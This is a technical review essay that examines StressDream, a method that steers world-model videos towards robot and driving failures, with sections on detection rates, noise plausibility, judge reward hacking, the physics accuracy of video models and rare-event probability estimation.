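In the robot experiments, Seo and colleagues tried to steer the videos towards spills from a closed coffee bag and from an open bag of sticky gummy bears. Neither bag spilled, but an open coffee bag did. The closed bag is a good control because its contents can't fall out. The gummy bears are a weaker control because the researchers elsewhere describe them as having a smaller risk of spilling, and count such spills as failures in one of their six robot tasks. The steering may therefore have missed a real failure. Each control is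 also a single example, so they can't show how often steering would produce an impossible spill.

### One hundred failed robot trials

The main robot test used 100 recorded failures from six tasks:

| Task | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Stack one wooden block on another | The block is not stacked, or falls off |
| Put a knife in a light plastic bowl | The knife falls out, or the bowl tips over |
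| Pull a knife from under a spoon on a plate | The knife stays behind, or the spoon falls off the plate |
| Pour coffee beans into a bowl | Any bean lands on the table |
| Put an open coffee bag in a container | Any bean leaves the bag |
| Put an open candy bag in a container | Any candy leaves the bag |

Ctrl-World received the first images and the recorded actions of each failed trial, and people judged whether the generated video showed a failure. Unsteered sampling detected 54% of the failures, and StressDream detected 94%. With 100 trials, the 95% intervals are about 44–63% and 87–97%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Robometer, a model that rates a robot's progress from video, also gave the steered videos lower scores for progress and success.

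The 54% doesn't prove that Ctrl-World gives failures too little probability, because even a perfect model would show some of these motions succeeding.

The 94% also needs care because it compares only two labels, failure and success. Suppose the real bag spilled when the robot lifted it, but the steered video shows it spilling as it lands in the container. The video would count as a correct detection, although an engineer who trusted it might fix the wrong part of the motion. Comparing the time and cause of each failure would be a stricter test.

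A method that showed a failure every time would detect 100%. The 94% is therefore meaningful only alongside results for trials that succeeded.

### Flagged trajectories that had succeeded

StressDream also produced failures for some recorded trajectories that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues decline to call this share a false-positive rate because the amount of coffee is hidden, so a careless motion may succeed with one bag and spill with the next. Many of the flagged trajectories did seem risky when they looked at them.

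The researchers' argument is sound in principle, but it could be used to excuse any wrong flag. With one recorded outcome per motion, nobody can tell a risky motion that happened to succeed from a safe one for which the search wrongly produced a failure. Their impression that many of the motions looked risky is also weak evidence if the people judging them knew which ones StressDream had flagged.

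Repeated trials could show whether the flags predict real failures. One could replay 50 flagged and 50 unflagged successes on the real robot, changing the amount of coffee each time. If ten of the flagged motions failed and only one of the others did, a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If the two groups failed equally often, the flags would be no use for predicting failures, however realistic the videos looked.

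Even then, a replay would test only the recorded motion, not the operator's skill. A person controlled the robot in these recordings while watching the real bag. If the beans had started to slip, that person might have tilted the bag back. In the steered video, the beans slip but the arm keeps to its recorded path. StressDream can therefore overstate how likely a person or policy is to fail when they can react to what they see.

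### Training a robot on the results

The policy experiment provides indirect evidence about these flags. Seo and colleagues started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. They trained two versions of it further on 40 successful demonstrations per task. They gave every demonstration a weight of 1 for the first version, and for the second they reduced the weight to 0.1 for demonstrations that failed after steering towards failure.

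These weights affected both how often training used a demonstration and how much it counted each time. If the two effects multiply, a flagged demonstration had about 1% of the influence of an unflagged one, which is close to deleting it.

On the real robot, the policy trained with equal weights succeeded in 39% of trials and the reweighted policy in 71%, over six tasks with 20 trials per task. The reweighted policy did better on every task. The 32-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points either way from random variation between trials, which doesn't include differences between training runs. Twenty trials are too few to tell how large the gain is on any single task.

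Only successful demonstrations that had been flagged lost weight. If the flags had been mostly arbitrary, the reweighted policy would just have had less data to learn from, and a gain this large would be surprising. So the flags probably identify something harmful in the demonstrations.

A gain from removing the flagged demonstrations need not mean that they carried a risk of the particular failure in the steered video. They might be clumsier in general, or show a less consistent way of doing the task, and removing them could help a policy for either reason. The size of the gain also depends on how many of the 40 demonstrations were careless, so a team whose operators already lowered every bag gently into the container would have little to remove.

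Seo and colleagues compared their method only with equal weighting. A stronger comparison would reduce the weight of the same number of demonstrations, chosen at random, to test whether it matters which ones are chosen. Another would reduce the weight of demonstrations that fail in any of ten unsteered videos, to test whether steering adds anything to ordinary sampling. A third would use a rule that needs no world model, such as giving less weight to demonstrations that release the bag from high up. If that rule worked equally well, the hours of video generation would be unnecessary for this task.

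## When does a steered future stop being plausible?

Calling a steered video plausible can mean that its starting noise looks random, that the world model would generate such a video, or that what it shows could happen in the real world. StressDream's penalties test only whether the noise looks random. Seo and colleagues define plausibility by the model's learned distribution, but state that this doesn't imply physical plausibility. A robot's designers mostly need to know whether what the video shows could really happen.

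| Claim | How to test it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The starting noise looks random | Calculate statistics of the noise vector | Ordinary sampling might practically never produce this outcome |
| The model would generate the video | Draw many ordinary samples | The model may have learned the physics wrongly |
| The world could produce the video | Measure the physics, run a simulation or repeat the motion on a real robot | The event may be too rare to matter |

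Earlier experiments show that one of these claims can be true when another is false. Guidance during denoising produced unusual images from ordinary starting noise. Without steering, Vista generated a video in which a van vanished instead of hitting the camera car, and it rarely generated crashes that had really happened.

### How much the noise tests let through

StressDream limits the length of Vista's noise vector to a narrow range, 960 ± 3, but this leaves the vector's direction almost unrestricted.

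Let $u$ be a direction in the noise space, written as a vector of length 1 and chosen before drawing any noise. The component of a random draw along $u$ is $u \cdot \epsilon$, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now take a vector of length 960 and shift it by 75 at right angles to itself, along $u$. By Pythagoras, its new length is

$$\sqrt{960^2 + 75^2} = \sqrt{927{,}225} \approx 962.9$$

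This is still inside the permitted band, but the chance that a random draw reaches 75 along $u$ is about $10^{-1224}$. If a spill required this shift, ordinary sampling would effectively never produce one, yet the noise would still pass the length check. The norm penalty wouldn't prevent the shift either, since shrinking the rest of the vector by 0.3% brings the length back to 960.

Less extreme cases are even harder to detect. A failure that requires a shift of 5 has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. That shift makes the vector only 0.013 longer, compared with a normal variation in length of 0.7.

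StressDream's step size limits the search more tightly than the length check does, because a whole search can move Vista's noise by only about 19. Even so, the probability that a random draw reaches 19 along a fixed direction is only about $10^{-80}$. This is a worst case, and StressDream's spills may be much more common. Noise vectors that produce spills may lie close to the starting point in many directions, in which case a short move could find a fairly common outcome.

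An outcome's rarity depends on which directions in the noise affect it. Every random draw of length 960 is 960 standard deviations out along its own direction, which is not unusual because nobody chose that direction beforehand. A test of the noise alone can't limit how rare the selected outcome is, because the test uses no information about which directions lead to spills.

The isotropy and spectral penalties rule out some shifts. If the search spreads the shift of 75 evenly, each of Vista's 921,600 noise values rises by 0.078. The isotropy penalty then increases only from about 0.040 to 0.048. The spectral penalty increases more, because the power at zero frequency, which measures the average of each slice, rises from about 1 to 57. How much this rise affects the penalty depends on how many other frequencies share the same bin.

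If instead half of the values rise by 0.078 and the other half fall by 0.078, in a random-looking pattern, the isotropy penalty changes by only about 0.0005 and the spectrum stays flat. Both penalties are good at detecting visible patterns in the noise, but they largely miss a shift that itself looks like noise.

Some patterned noise also passes all three penalties. For example, one could copy the noise for a single frame into all 25 frames and rescale the result to length 960. The isotropy penalty shuffles the values, which hides the repetition, and the spectral penalty treats each frame separately, so all three penalties would stay near their usual values. But the denoiser was trained on noise that is independent from frame to frame. A fourth penalty could compare the frames, but the number of statistics one could check is unlimited.

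Optimised noise can look more random than ordinary draws. In the simulated-car test, ordinary draws had an average spectral penalty of 0.03, while StressDream's optimised noise scored 0.00. A spectrum that flat is unusual for random noise, so a very low penalty may only show that the search has minimised it.

### A higher score without the event

A video that the model readily generates can get a high score without showing the intended failure. When the robot has to pull a knife from under a spoon, the question for the VLM is "Is the red spoon in the green plate?", and "no" means failure. A clip in which the spoon fades away could meet this criterion just as well as one in which it falls. The question doesn't mention the knife, so the search doesn't favour clips in which the knife stays behind, although that is also a failure in this task.

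Most of the detailed evidence on reward hacking comes from still images. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image model Janus-Pro to raise various automatic scores. One, HPS, predicts which images people will prefer. Another uses the object detector Grounding DINO to check that the requested objects are present. Training on either raised that score but lowered scores of other kinds. Every version of the model also produced distorted images, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

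To test whether the scores penalise such defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because a defective object, such as a chair with a melted leg, is still recognisable.

They then built a separate judge for defects. It asks a VLM whether an image contains anything unrealistic and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", much as StressDream's criterion does. After they had tuned the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images, it scored the clean image higher in 80% of the pairs. Adding this judge to the training made the images more realistic, as measured by a separate benchmark:

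| Score used in training | Realism without the defect judge | Realism with the defect judge |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Combining HPS and Grounding DINO helped slightly, but adding a judge designed to find defects helped much more. However, adding the judge lowered the HPS-trained model's aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The untrained model had a realism score of only 0.36, so training raised realism on this benchmark even without the defect judge. The evidence for reward hacking is therefore the distorted images and the other falling scores.

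StressDream gives an optimiser less freedom than this kind of training. It leaves the network unchanged and stops after 10 or 20 videos, whereas the image model's weights changed over about 3,000 training steps. Stopping early limits reward hacking, but according to *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), which also studies image models, it doesn't address the causes. To counter reward hacking in StressDream, Seo and colleagues suggest combining several scores or adding measures of video quality.

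Checking clips with a second VLM helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the VLM used in the search. Suppose the search finds implausible clips that the first VLM rates as plausible. If the second VLM makes the same mistake on 5% of them, the check removes the other 95%, but if the two models were trained on similar data and the second is wrong on half of the clips, it removes only half.

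The second judge's score is independent evidence of plausibility only if the judge is kept out of the search. Adding it to the search objective makes it harder for an implausible future to score well, but the search can then exploit the second judge's errors too. A tester who does this needs another judge to check the result.

Seo and colleagues assessed their driving videos with video-quality measures from WorldLens, a 2025 benchmark for driving world models. These measures can detect melting cars and flickering scenery, but a real collision also changes shapes abruptly and shakes the camera, so adding such a measure to the objective could favour clips without a crash. WorldLens also has a score trained on human ratings of realism, physical plausibility and safety, which might handle crashes better, but its developers had not released the scoring model.

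### How well do video models obey physics?

Even with typical noise and an accurate judge, a steered video can only be as realistic as the world model allows. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight general video models on 40 simple experiments, with four videos from each model per experiment. They measured the motion with tracking software and checked ratios, which don't depend on the scale of the picture. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it covers.

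The best model, ByteDance's Seedance-2.5, scored 57.8 out of 100, and the worst scored 18.8. Gao, Liu and colleagues checked the measurements by running them on simple animations drawn to follow the correct laws. These scored 97.5 on average, so the measuring software explains little of the models' shortfall, at least for clean images.

The results varied widely between experiments:

| Experiment | Best model's score | Average of eight models |
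|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 99 | 96 |
| Angle of a sandpile | 99 | 86 |
| Object toppling over its edge | 67 | 27 |
| Free fall | 35 | 27 |
| Sand and water flowing out of containers | 38 | 16 |
| Collision of two equal masses | 26 | 15 |

The models did well when the correct outcome was a stable shape, such as a level surface or a heap of sand. They did badly when objects had to fall, flow or hit each other, as they do in spills and collisions.

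The free-fall videos also show that visual consistency is weak evidence of physical plausibility. The ball stayed intact and moved continuously, but it didn't fall the way a real ball does. A VLM first scored each video's consistency from 0 to 100, based on whether objects persisted and the scene stayed continuous, and all the free-fall videos reached the required 80. Consistency makes up 15% of the total score, so it contributed between 12 and 15 of the average 26.6 points. The physics measurements make up the other 85%, so they must have averaged only about 14 to 17 out of 100.

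These scores are strict. Most of the measurements turn an error $e$ into a score with the formula

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + |e|/a}$$

where $a$ sets the tolerance. For two pendulums, $e$ is the relative error in the squared ratio of their periods, and $a$ is 0.20. If one pendulum is four times as long as the other, its period should be twice as long. A video in which it is 1.8 times as long has an error of 0.19 and scores only 0.51. A total of 58 therefore doesn't mean that 42% of the videos show something impossible.

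Individual scores are also noisy. When ranking pairs of videos from the same experiment, the evaluator agreed with a human rater on 52% of pairs, counting ties, while human raters agreed with each other on 57%. Neither Vista nor Ctrl-World was tested, and a model trained further on one robot's tasks may handle those tasks better than a general model handles pendulums.

Similar measurements could test steered videos directly. If a car ahead goes from 50 km/h to a standstill in half a second without hitting anything, it is braking at almost three times the acceleration of gravity, which ordinary tyres can't do. For the coffee bag, Ctrl-World's rate of five frames per second is too low for this test. A bean takes about 0.2 seconds to fall 20 centimetres, which is about the time between two frames. The whole fall can happen in that gap, so its acceleration couldn't be measured from the video.

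### The right outcome for the wrong reason

A spill is usually the end of a chain of events: the bag slips, tips over and releases the beans. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video models generate such chains correctly. The researchers built 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off others, gave nine openly available models the first frame of each, and compared the generated motion with the simulation.

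The basic measure is the share of the area with motion in either video that has motion in both. It averaged 0.194. Requiring the motion to happen at the same time lowered the average to 0.043. Part of this drop may be harmless, because a chain reaction that starts half a second late gets a low score even if every step is right. Each scene also has only one reference simulation, and a small difference at the start can change everything after it.

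Li and colleagues also gave the models increasingly explicit prompts, from a description of the scene to an account of the main chain of events. The fuller prompts made the described events more likely to appear, but did less to make them unfold correctly. StressDream's question about spilled beans names only the final event, so the search could find a clip in which beans appear on the table without the bag tipping, and the VLM's answer would still be "yes". Asking a separate judge what caused the spill, and whether the cause came first, would be a useful check.

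Li and colleagues also removed an object from a scene, or changed its position, size or mass. The models were poor at changing the video only where the altered object made a difference. Comparing two robot plans requires the same ability. If lowering the release height also changes how full the bag looks, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the height.

One could try to correct the physics during sampling. Seo and colleagues propose adding measures of physical consistency to the search objective, and they cite a 2026 method by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues that uses a latent world model to bring generated videos closer to real physics during sampling. Such methods can help the sampler find the more realistic videos among those the generator can produce. But if the generator has never learned how beans pour, it may not be able to produce a realistic video of them pouring. The model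 that checks the physics can also have gaps.

Realistic video is weak evidence that a steered future is plausible. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed in *When World Models Dream Wrong* that small changes to the map and object inputs of driving world models can produce realistic video with wrong content, such as missing or extra vehicles. They searched for these changes deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary input errors have the same effect.

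### Dangers the model never learned

Steering can also miss a real danger. In the control experiment, for example, the original Vista produced few convincing collisions even when steered. If the search finds no failure, the plan may be safe or the model may never have learned the relevant failure, and the video looks the same either way.

More training data reduces this risk but can't remove it. If the coffee bag's seam splits in 1% of ordinary trials, there is an 18% chance that 170 trials, the number Seo and colleagues used for the open bag, include no split seam. A model trained without any examples of a split seam will probably continue every video with an intact one, and asking the VLM about a split seam won't teach the model how a seam splits.

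The penalties can make this harder to notice. With them, a search for an event the model hasn't learned may return an ordinary, realistic video of the bag landing safely, whereas an unpenalized search might produce obvious nonsense, which would at least show the tester that the model can't depict the event. To interpret a video of a safe landing, a tester needs to know whether the model can generate the failure in another scene where it certainly happened.

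### Longer videos are harder to steer

StressDream optimises a long Ctrl-World video one window at a time, so a ten-second motion takes ten separate searches. Searching separately creates several problems that the noise penalties can't detect.

The probabilities of the selected events multiply across windows. Suppose the search finds a slightly unlucky outcome in each of ten windows, and each outcome has a 10% chance given what came before. No single window would look strange, but the chance of the whole sequence is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. Each noise vector could pass every test, because the tests treat the windows separately.

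Errors in the images accumulate too. If a steered window ends with a few beans partly merged into the bag, the next window has to continue from that picture. The next window's starting noise may be typical, but the frames it continues from are unlike the real camera images the model trained on. If each window has a 5% chance of introducing a serious error, 40% of ten-second videos will contain at least one.

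The criterion can also mislead in the early windows. In the task of putting a knife into a bowl, the VLM has to answer "Is the knife placed inside of the blue bowl without falling out?" Before the arm reaches the bowl, the correct answer is "no" however the motion will end, so the failure score is high from the start and gives the search little guidance about how to make the knife fall out later. A question about the whole motion would avoid this, but the search would have to generate all the remaining windows before it could score a change to the first.

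Optimising all ten noise vectors together would make it possible to limit how far the search moves over the whole motion, so that unlikely events compound less. However, it would mean searching over 576,000 noise values and generating a complete ten-second video for every update. Steering only the window in which the bag lands and sampling the others normally would take less compute, but could miss a failure that begins earlier.

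The simulated car results are somewhat encouraging, because StressDream raised few false alarms even though each drive is a long chain of separate predictions. But each image shows the car's position and heading almost completely, and the model doesn't have to keep track of hidden beans or a slipping grip. The Vista driving tests provide no evidence about longer steered drives, because each covered only a single window.

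## How probable is a failure found by steering?

Suppose steering finds a realistic spill for each of two release heights. One spill might happen once in a hundred drops and the other once in a million. Most designers would try to remove the first risk and accept the second. The worst-case formula that Seo and colleagues use treats them alike, because it compares only the highest score each plan can produce.

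### Worst case, average and the worst few percent

Let action A lose two beans in 20% of trials and action B lose 30 beans in 1% of trials. The expected cost is the average number of beans lost. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst share $\beta$ of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. For a cost $L$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(L) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(L - t,\, 0)]}{\beta} \right\}$$

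The minimum is at the loss $t$ where the worst share of outcomes begins. For action A, every outcome in the worst 5% loses two beans, so the CVaR is 2. For action B, a fifth of the worst 5% lose 30 beans and the rest lose none, so the CVaR is 6.

| Action | Expected cost | Average of worst 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two beans, 20% of trials | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| B: 30 beans, 1% of trials | 0.3 | 6 | 30 |
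| B, if its spill happens once in a million trials | 0.00003 | 0.0006 | 30 |

B has a slightly lower expected cost, but A has a lower CVaR. If B's spill is a one-in-a-million event, B also has the lower CVaR, while A still has the lower worst-case cost. A smaller $\beta$ makes CVaR more cautious. It equals the expected cost when $\beta$ is 100% and approaches the worst case as $\beta$ approaches zero.

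For spilled beans, 200 ordinary clips would give a rough estimate of CVaR, since the worst 5% would be ten clips. Collisions with pedestrians are harder to assess this way. The harm is so severe that it matters whether they occur in one clip in 10,000 or one in a million, and 200 clips would probably contain no collision at either rate.

### Counting needs about a million videos

If an event has a small probability $p$ under the model, the relative error of an estimate from $N$ ordinary clips is about

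$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

An error of 10% therefore requires enough clips to contain about 100 failures. For $p = 0.0001$, that is a million clips, which would take one H100 two to four years to generate at Vista's speed. A thousand H100s would take 17 to 33 hours, but the result would cover only one plan in one scene.

The judge that labels the clips also has to be extremely accurate. If 100 clips in a million show a real crash, and a VLM judge mistakes one safe clip in 1,000 for a crash, it will label about 1,000 safe clips as crashes, ten times the number of real ones.

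### Weighting the steered samples

Steered samples contain many more failures, but counting them directly would overstate the risk. Importance weighting corrects for this. If the steered samples come from a distribution $q$ and the model's own distribution is $p$, the probability of an event $E$ is

$$P(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}_E(x)\, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_E(x)$ is 1 if $x$ shows the event and 0 otherwise. A failure that steering made 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure.

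A model with a single noise value might fail whenever that value is below −3.72, which happens in one draw out of 10,000. If a tester instead draws from a Gaussian centred on −3.72, half of the draws fail. A failure right at −3.72 has a weight of about 0.001, and one at −4.5 has a weight of about 0.00005. The weighted average is again 0.0001. Estimating it to within a 10% error takes about 420 of these draws, compared with a million if the tester counts failures in ordinary draws.

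This only works if the tester can calculate $q$. In StressDream, each optimised noise vector is the end point of a search from a random starting point. Its density depends on how the search stretches or squeezes the space around each starting point. That would be very hard to compute in 921,600 dimensions, so a StressDream video has no usable weight.

### Tropical cyclones over Miami

Manshausen and colleagues calculated such weights for Climate in a Bottle, a diffusion model of the atmosphere. They used a classifier to guide the model towards September weather with a tropical cyclone over Miami. They then computed each sample's density with and without guidance, and used the ratio as its weight.

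Guidance made cyclones about ten times more frequent. The weighted estimates agreed with ordinary counting to within two standard errors at every detection threshold. At the strictest threshold, about 4,700 ordinary samples contained six cyclones, and the same number of guided samples contained 38. A storm tracker that doesn't use the classifier confirmed all 38.

Guiding and weighting the samples reduced the relative error only from 41% to 34%, which ordinary sampling could have matched with about 45% more samples. Each guided and weighted sample took 33 times as long as an ordinary one, so when failures were this rare, counting them in ordinary samples was much faster.

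The weights were also fragile. In a test with 704 samples per setting, the estimate depended heavily on when the guidance was active:

| Guidance | Estimated probability of a cyclone |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary counting) | 1.7% |
| Weak, within a narrow range of noise levels | 2.0% |
| Equally weak, during the whole generation | 133% |
| A tenth as strong, during the whole generation | 0.1% |

In theory, all four settings should give the same answer. But a probability of 133% is impossible, and the last estimate, 0.1%, is about 17 times too low. In both cases, a single sample contributed most of the total weight. Without the ordinary samples for comparison, the 0.1% would have looked reasonable.

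The weighted estimates were also wrong when the researchers guided the model towards cyclones but measured wind speed. They were too high at moderate wind speeds, because much of the weight came from windy weather without a cyclone. Steering with a VLM's score and then having people count the real spills could cause a similar problem. Real spills that the VLM tends to miss would rarely appear among the steered clips, but would carry very large weights when they did.

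### How DireSMC keeps track of the odds

Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, calculate the weights during generation. Their method, DireSMC, steers a population of half-finished samples (particles), much as Feynman-Kac steering does, but is designed to output a probability as well as samples:

1. Start $N$ particles from random noise, each with weight 1.
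2. Move each particle by one random denoising step, with guidance that shifts the step towards the event.
3. Update the particle's weight, using the odds of that step with and without guidance.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set in proportion to the weights and give every copy the average weight. Then move the copies slightly at random so that they differ.
5. Repeat until the samples are finished, then combine the weights of those that show the event.

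The update in step 3 is

$$w^{\tau-1} = w^\tau \cdot e^{\,r_{\tau-1}(x^{\tau-1}) - r_\tau(x^\tau)} \cdot \frac{P(x^{\tau-1} \mid x^\tau)}{Q(x^{\tau-1} \mid x^\tau)}$$

$P$ is the density of the unguided step, $Q$ is the density of the guided one, and the reward $r_\tau$ estimates how close a particle is to the event. Both are Gaussians with the same standard deviation but different centres, so computing their ratio takes no extra run of the network. Suppose the unguided step is centred on 0, guidance moves the centre to 0.5, and the standard deviation is 1. If the particle lands at 0.8, the ratio $P/Q$ is 0.76. If all fifty steps had that ratio, their product would be about one in a million.

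Step 4 uses the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. Four particles with weights of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of 1.9. In one test, Subedi and colleagues resampled whenever the effective sample size fell below half the number of particles.

The final estimate removes the reward's influence from the weights:

$$\hat{P}(E) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n^0\, e^{-r_0(x_n^0)}\, \mathbf{1}_E(x_n^0)$$

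Without resampling, all the reward terms cancel, leaving only the product of the step ratios. The rewards still determine the direction of the guidance and indicate early on which particles are worth copying.

For events such as "the average temperature exceeds a threshold", the reward is a smoothed version of the yes-or-no condition, so particles that don't meet the condition still have a gradient toward it. The reward is computed on the denoiser's estimate of the finished sample. Because this estimate is poor at high noise, the guidance starts at zero and grows as generation proceeds.

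### What the unbiasedness theorem guarantees

Subedi and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs equals the event's probability under the sampler. This holds for any number of particles and for any reward, even one that steers badly, under these conditions:

- Guided steps can reach every place that unguided steps can.
- The reward is zero at pure noise, and the total weight it implies at the end is finite.
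- The small random moves after resampling leave the intended distribution at that noise level unchanged.

The last condition held only approximately in their experiments. The moves are designed to sample from the distribution that infinitely small denoising steps would produce, not the one the actual steps produce. The resulting error shrinks as the number of steps grows. A learned denoiser adds a separate error, because the moves rely on its output being the exact gradient of some function, which training doesn't ensure.

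An unbiased method can still give a useless estimate in a single run. If it returns zero in 999 runs and 1,000 times the true probability in one, its average over those 1,000 runs is exactly right. How much the estimates vary depends on how well the guidance works.

### Speed-ups of 9 to 1,413 times

The main test used a diffusion model that generates monthly climate maps. The target was an unusually hot and dry July in the Pacific Northwest, at three levels of severity. Each run used 1,024 particles and 200 denoising steps. The reference probabilities came from about ten million ordinary samples.

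| Reference probability | Average estimate relative to reference | Spread between 16 runs | Speed-up over counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.97 | 7% | 9 times |
| 0.02% | 0.99 | 11% | 47 times |
| 0.0014% | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 times |

The speed-up accounts for the extra computation that guidance requires. Each guided sample appears, from the figures, to have taken seven or eight times as much computation as an ordinary one. Counting takes more computation as the event gets rarer, but the spread of DireSMC's estimates stayed about the same.

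The researchers also kept one temperature threshold fixed and varied the amount of global warming from zero to four degrees. They used the same settings throughout, and the estimated probability of exceeding the threshold rose from about one in a million to near certainty. Someone testing a robot might similarly vary the release height to find where spills become a concern.

In a two-dimensional problem with a known answer, Subedi and colleagues compared DireSMC with the density-ratio method from the cyclone work. The event had a probability of 0.0014%, and they gave both methods ideal guidance. With 50 denoising steps, the density-ratio estimate was 156% too high and DireSMC's was 2% too low. With 500 steps, the errors were 15% and 1%. The density-ratio method has to run the sampler backwards from each finished sample, and when the steps are large the backward path doesn't retrace the forward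 one. Vista and Ctrl-World also use 50 steps.

DireSMC can still give inaccurate estimates with poor settings. Halving the smoothing width that the reward uses during most of the generation lowered the average estimate for a dry July to 78% of the correct value and raised the spread between runs from 7% to 43%. The researchers could detect the error because they had a reference value. Someone testing a new robot plan would have no such value and would have to rely on the spread between repeated runs, which may not reveal an error that all the runs share.

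### What a video version would need

These experiments cover small test problems and maps of the atmosphere. In robotics, Yu and colleagues use weighted particles to find unusual action sequences, which they repair and add to a policy's training data. However, they aim to discover behaviours. Seo and colleagues report how many failures StressDream detects but don't estimate how probable each one is.

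Using DireSMC with Vista or Ctrl-World would first require replacing the deterministic sampler with one that adds fresh noise at each step. In a deterministic sampler, the guided and unguided steps each lead to a single point, and if those points differ, there is no ratio to calculate. As with other particle methods, the criterion would also have to work on half-finished videos.

A tester could carry the weights from one window of a long video to the next, because each new window only adds more steps to multiply. This would help because searching each window separately can produce a video that depends on an unlikely coincidence in every window. Such a video would have a tiny weight, so the tester could see that it matters little.

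If Vista also needed 1,024 particles, each using eight times the ordinary compute, one estimate would take about six to eleven days on a single H100. That is far faster than the two to four years needed to estimate a probability of 0.0001 by counting, but still slow for comparing many plans. Video could also need many more particles, because it is harder to guide samples towards a spill than towards a regional average temperature.

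### Can the search distance reveal the probability?

StressDream does provide one number for free: how far it moved the noise before a failure appeared. A short move might suggest a common failure, and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality describes what the distance can prove. Let $p$ be the probability of the region of noise that leads to failure, and let $\Phi(z)$ be the chance that a standard Gaussian draw is below $z$. Then

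$$\Pr(\text{a random start lies within distance } d \text{ of a failure}) \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + d\big)$$

If failures have a probability of $p = 2.3\%$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p) = -2$, so at least half of random starts lie within a distance of 2 of a failure. If the probability is 0.01%, at least half lie within 3.72 and at least 99% within about 6.

A 20-video Vista search can move a distance of about 19. If a failure's probability is above roughly $10^{-80}$, then by the inequality it lies within that distance of at least half of all starting points. The distance limit is therefore unlikely to be the main reason StressDream misses a failure that matters. Finding the right direction among 921,600 dimensions is harder than moving far enough.

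The inequality also gives an upper limit on the probability. If more than half of all starts had no failure within a distance of 3.72, failures would be rarer than one in 10,000. But StressDream can't establish that condition, because its search can miss failures that exist.

The distance moved sets no matching lower limit on a failure's probability, because the region of noise space that produces the failure may be very thin. Suppose a video shows a spill whenever the first noise value is within a millionth of a whole number. Every starting point is then within 0.5 of one that produces a spill, but only about two draws in a million produce a spill.

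A tester could check for slivers by mixing the optimised noise with a little fresh noise:

$$\epsilon' = \sqrt{1 - s^2}\;\epsilon^* + s z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Remixing at $s = 0.1$ moves Vista's noise by about 96, five times as far as the whole search did, but keeps 99.5% of any shift the search made in a particular direction. If most of the remixed videos still show a spill, the failure doesn't depend on an exact pattern of noise, but this wouldn't give the failure's probability.

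### The same shortcut in structural engineering

Engineers have long used distance to estimate how likely a structure is to fail. In the first-order reliability method, they describe uncertain quantities such as loads and material strength with standard Gaussian variables, find the failure point nearest to the origin, and treat the edge of the failure region as flat there. If that point is a distance $b$ from the origin, the estimated probability of failure is $\Phi(-b)$, or about 0.13% for $b = 3$.

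This can work well with a few variables and a nearly flat edge. With thousands of variables, a very slight curve can ruin it. Take Ctrl-World's 57,600 noise values and suppose that failure occurs when

$$\epsilon_1 < -3 - 0.00005 \sum_{j \ge 2} \epsilon_j^2$$

The nearest failure is still at a distance of 3, where all the other values are zero. But in a random draw the sum is about 57,600, so $\epsilon_1$ must be below about −5.88 for a failure to occur. The true probability is about two in a billion, so the estimate is roughly 650,000 times too high. If the edge curved the other way, the method would understate the risk.

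The nearest failure point is also unlike anything the denoiser was trained on, because its length is 3, while ordinary noise for Ctrl-World has a length of about 240. StressDream avoids this problem by starting from random noise, but its distances then depend on the starting point and can't replace $b$ in the formula.

### The answer is the model's probability

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the model as trained, with its particular sampler settings. Subedi and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the probability in the data distribution only if the denoiser is exact and the number of steps keeps growing. A precise estimate of the probability of a crash could therefore be far too low if the driving model has survivorship bias.

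How often the cyclone model generated cyclones over Miami depended on details of its training. With the originally published weights, it generated fewer than the historical record contains, so even a correct calculation of their probability under that model could have understated the danger. Manshausen and colleagues found that the frequency varied between snapshots of the same training run. Averaging the weights over training brought the frequency into line with the record, but strong winds remained too rare.

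Comparing two plans' estimated failure probabilities may be safer than trusting either one, since an error that halves both leaves their order unchanged. But a world model's error can differ between plans. In tests by Quevedo and colleagues, the error changed direction when the policy's actions became noisy.

Real trials can check a model's probabilities for the more common outcomes. If a model gives a bag a 5% chance of tipping over, 475 real drops would measure the actual rate to within about 20%. The same precision for a one-in-10,000 spill would take about 250,000 drops.
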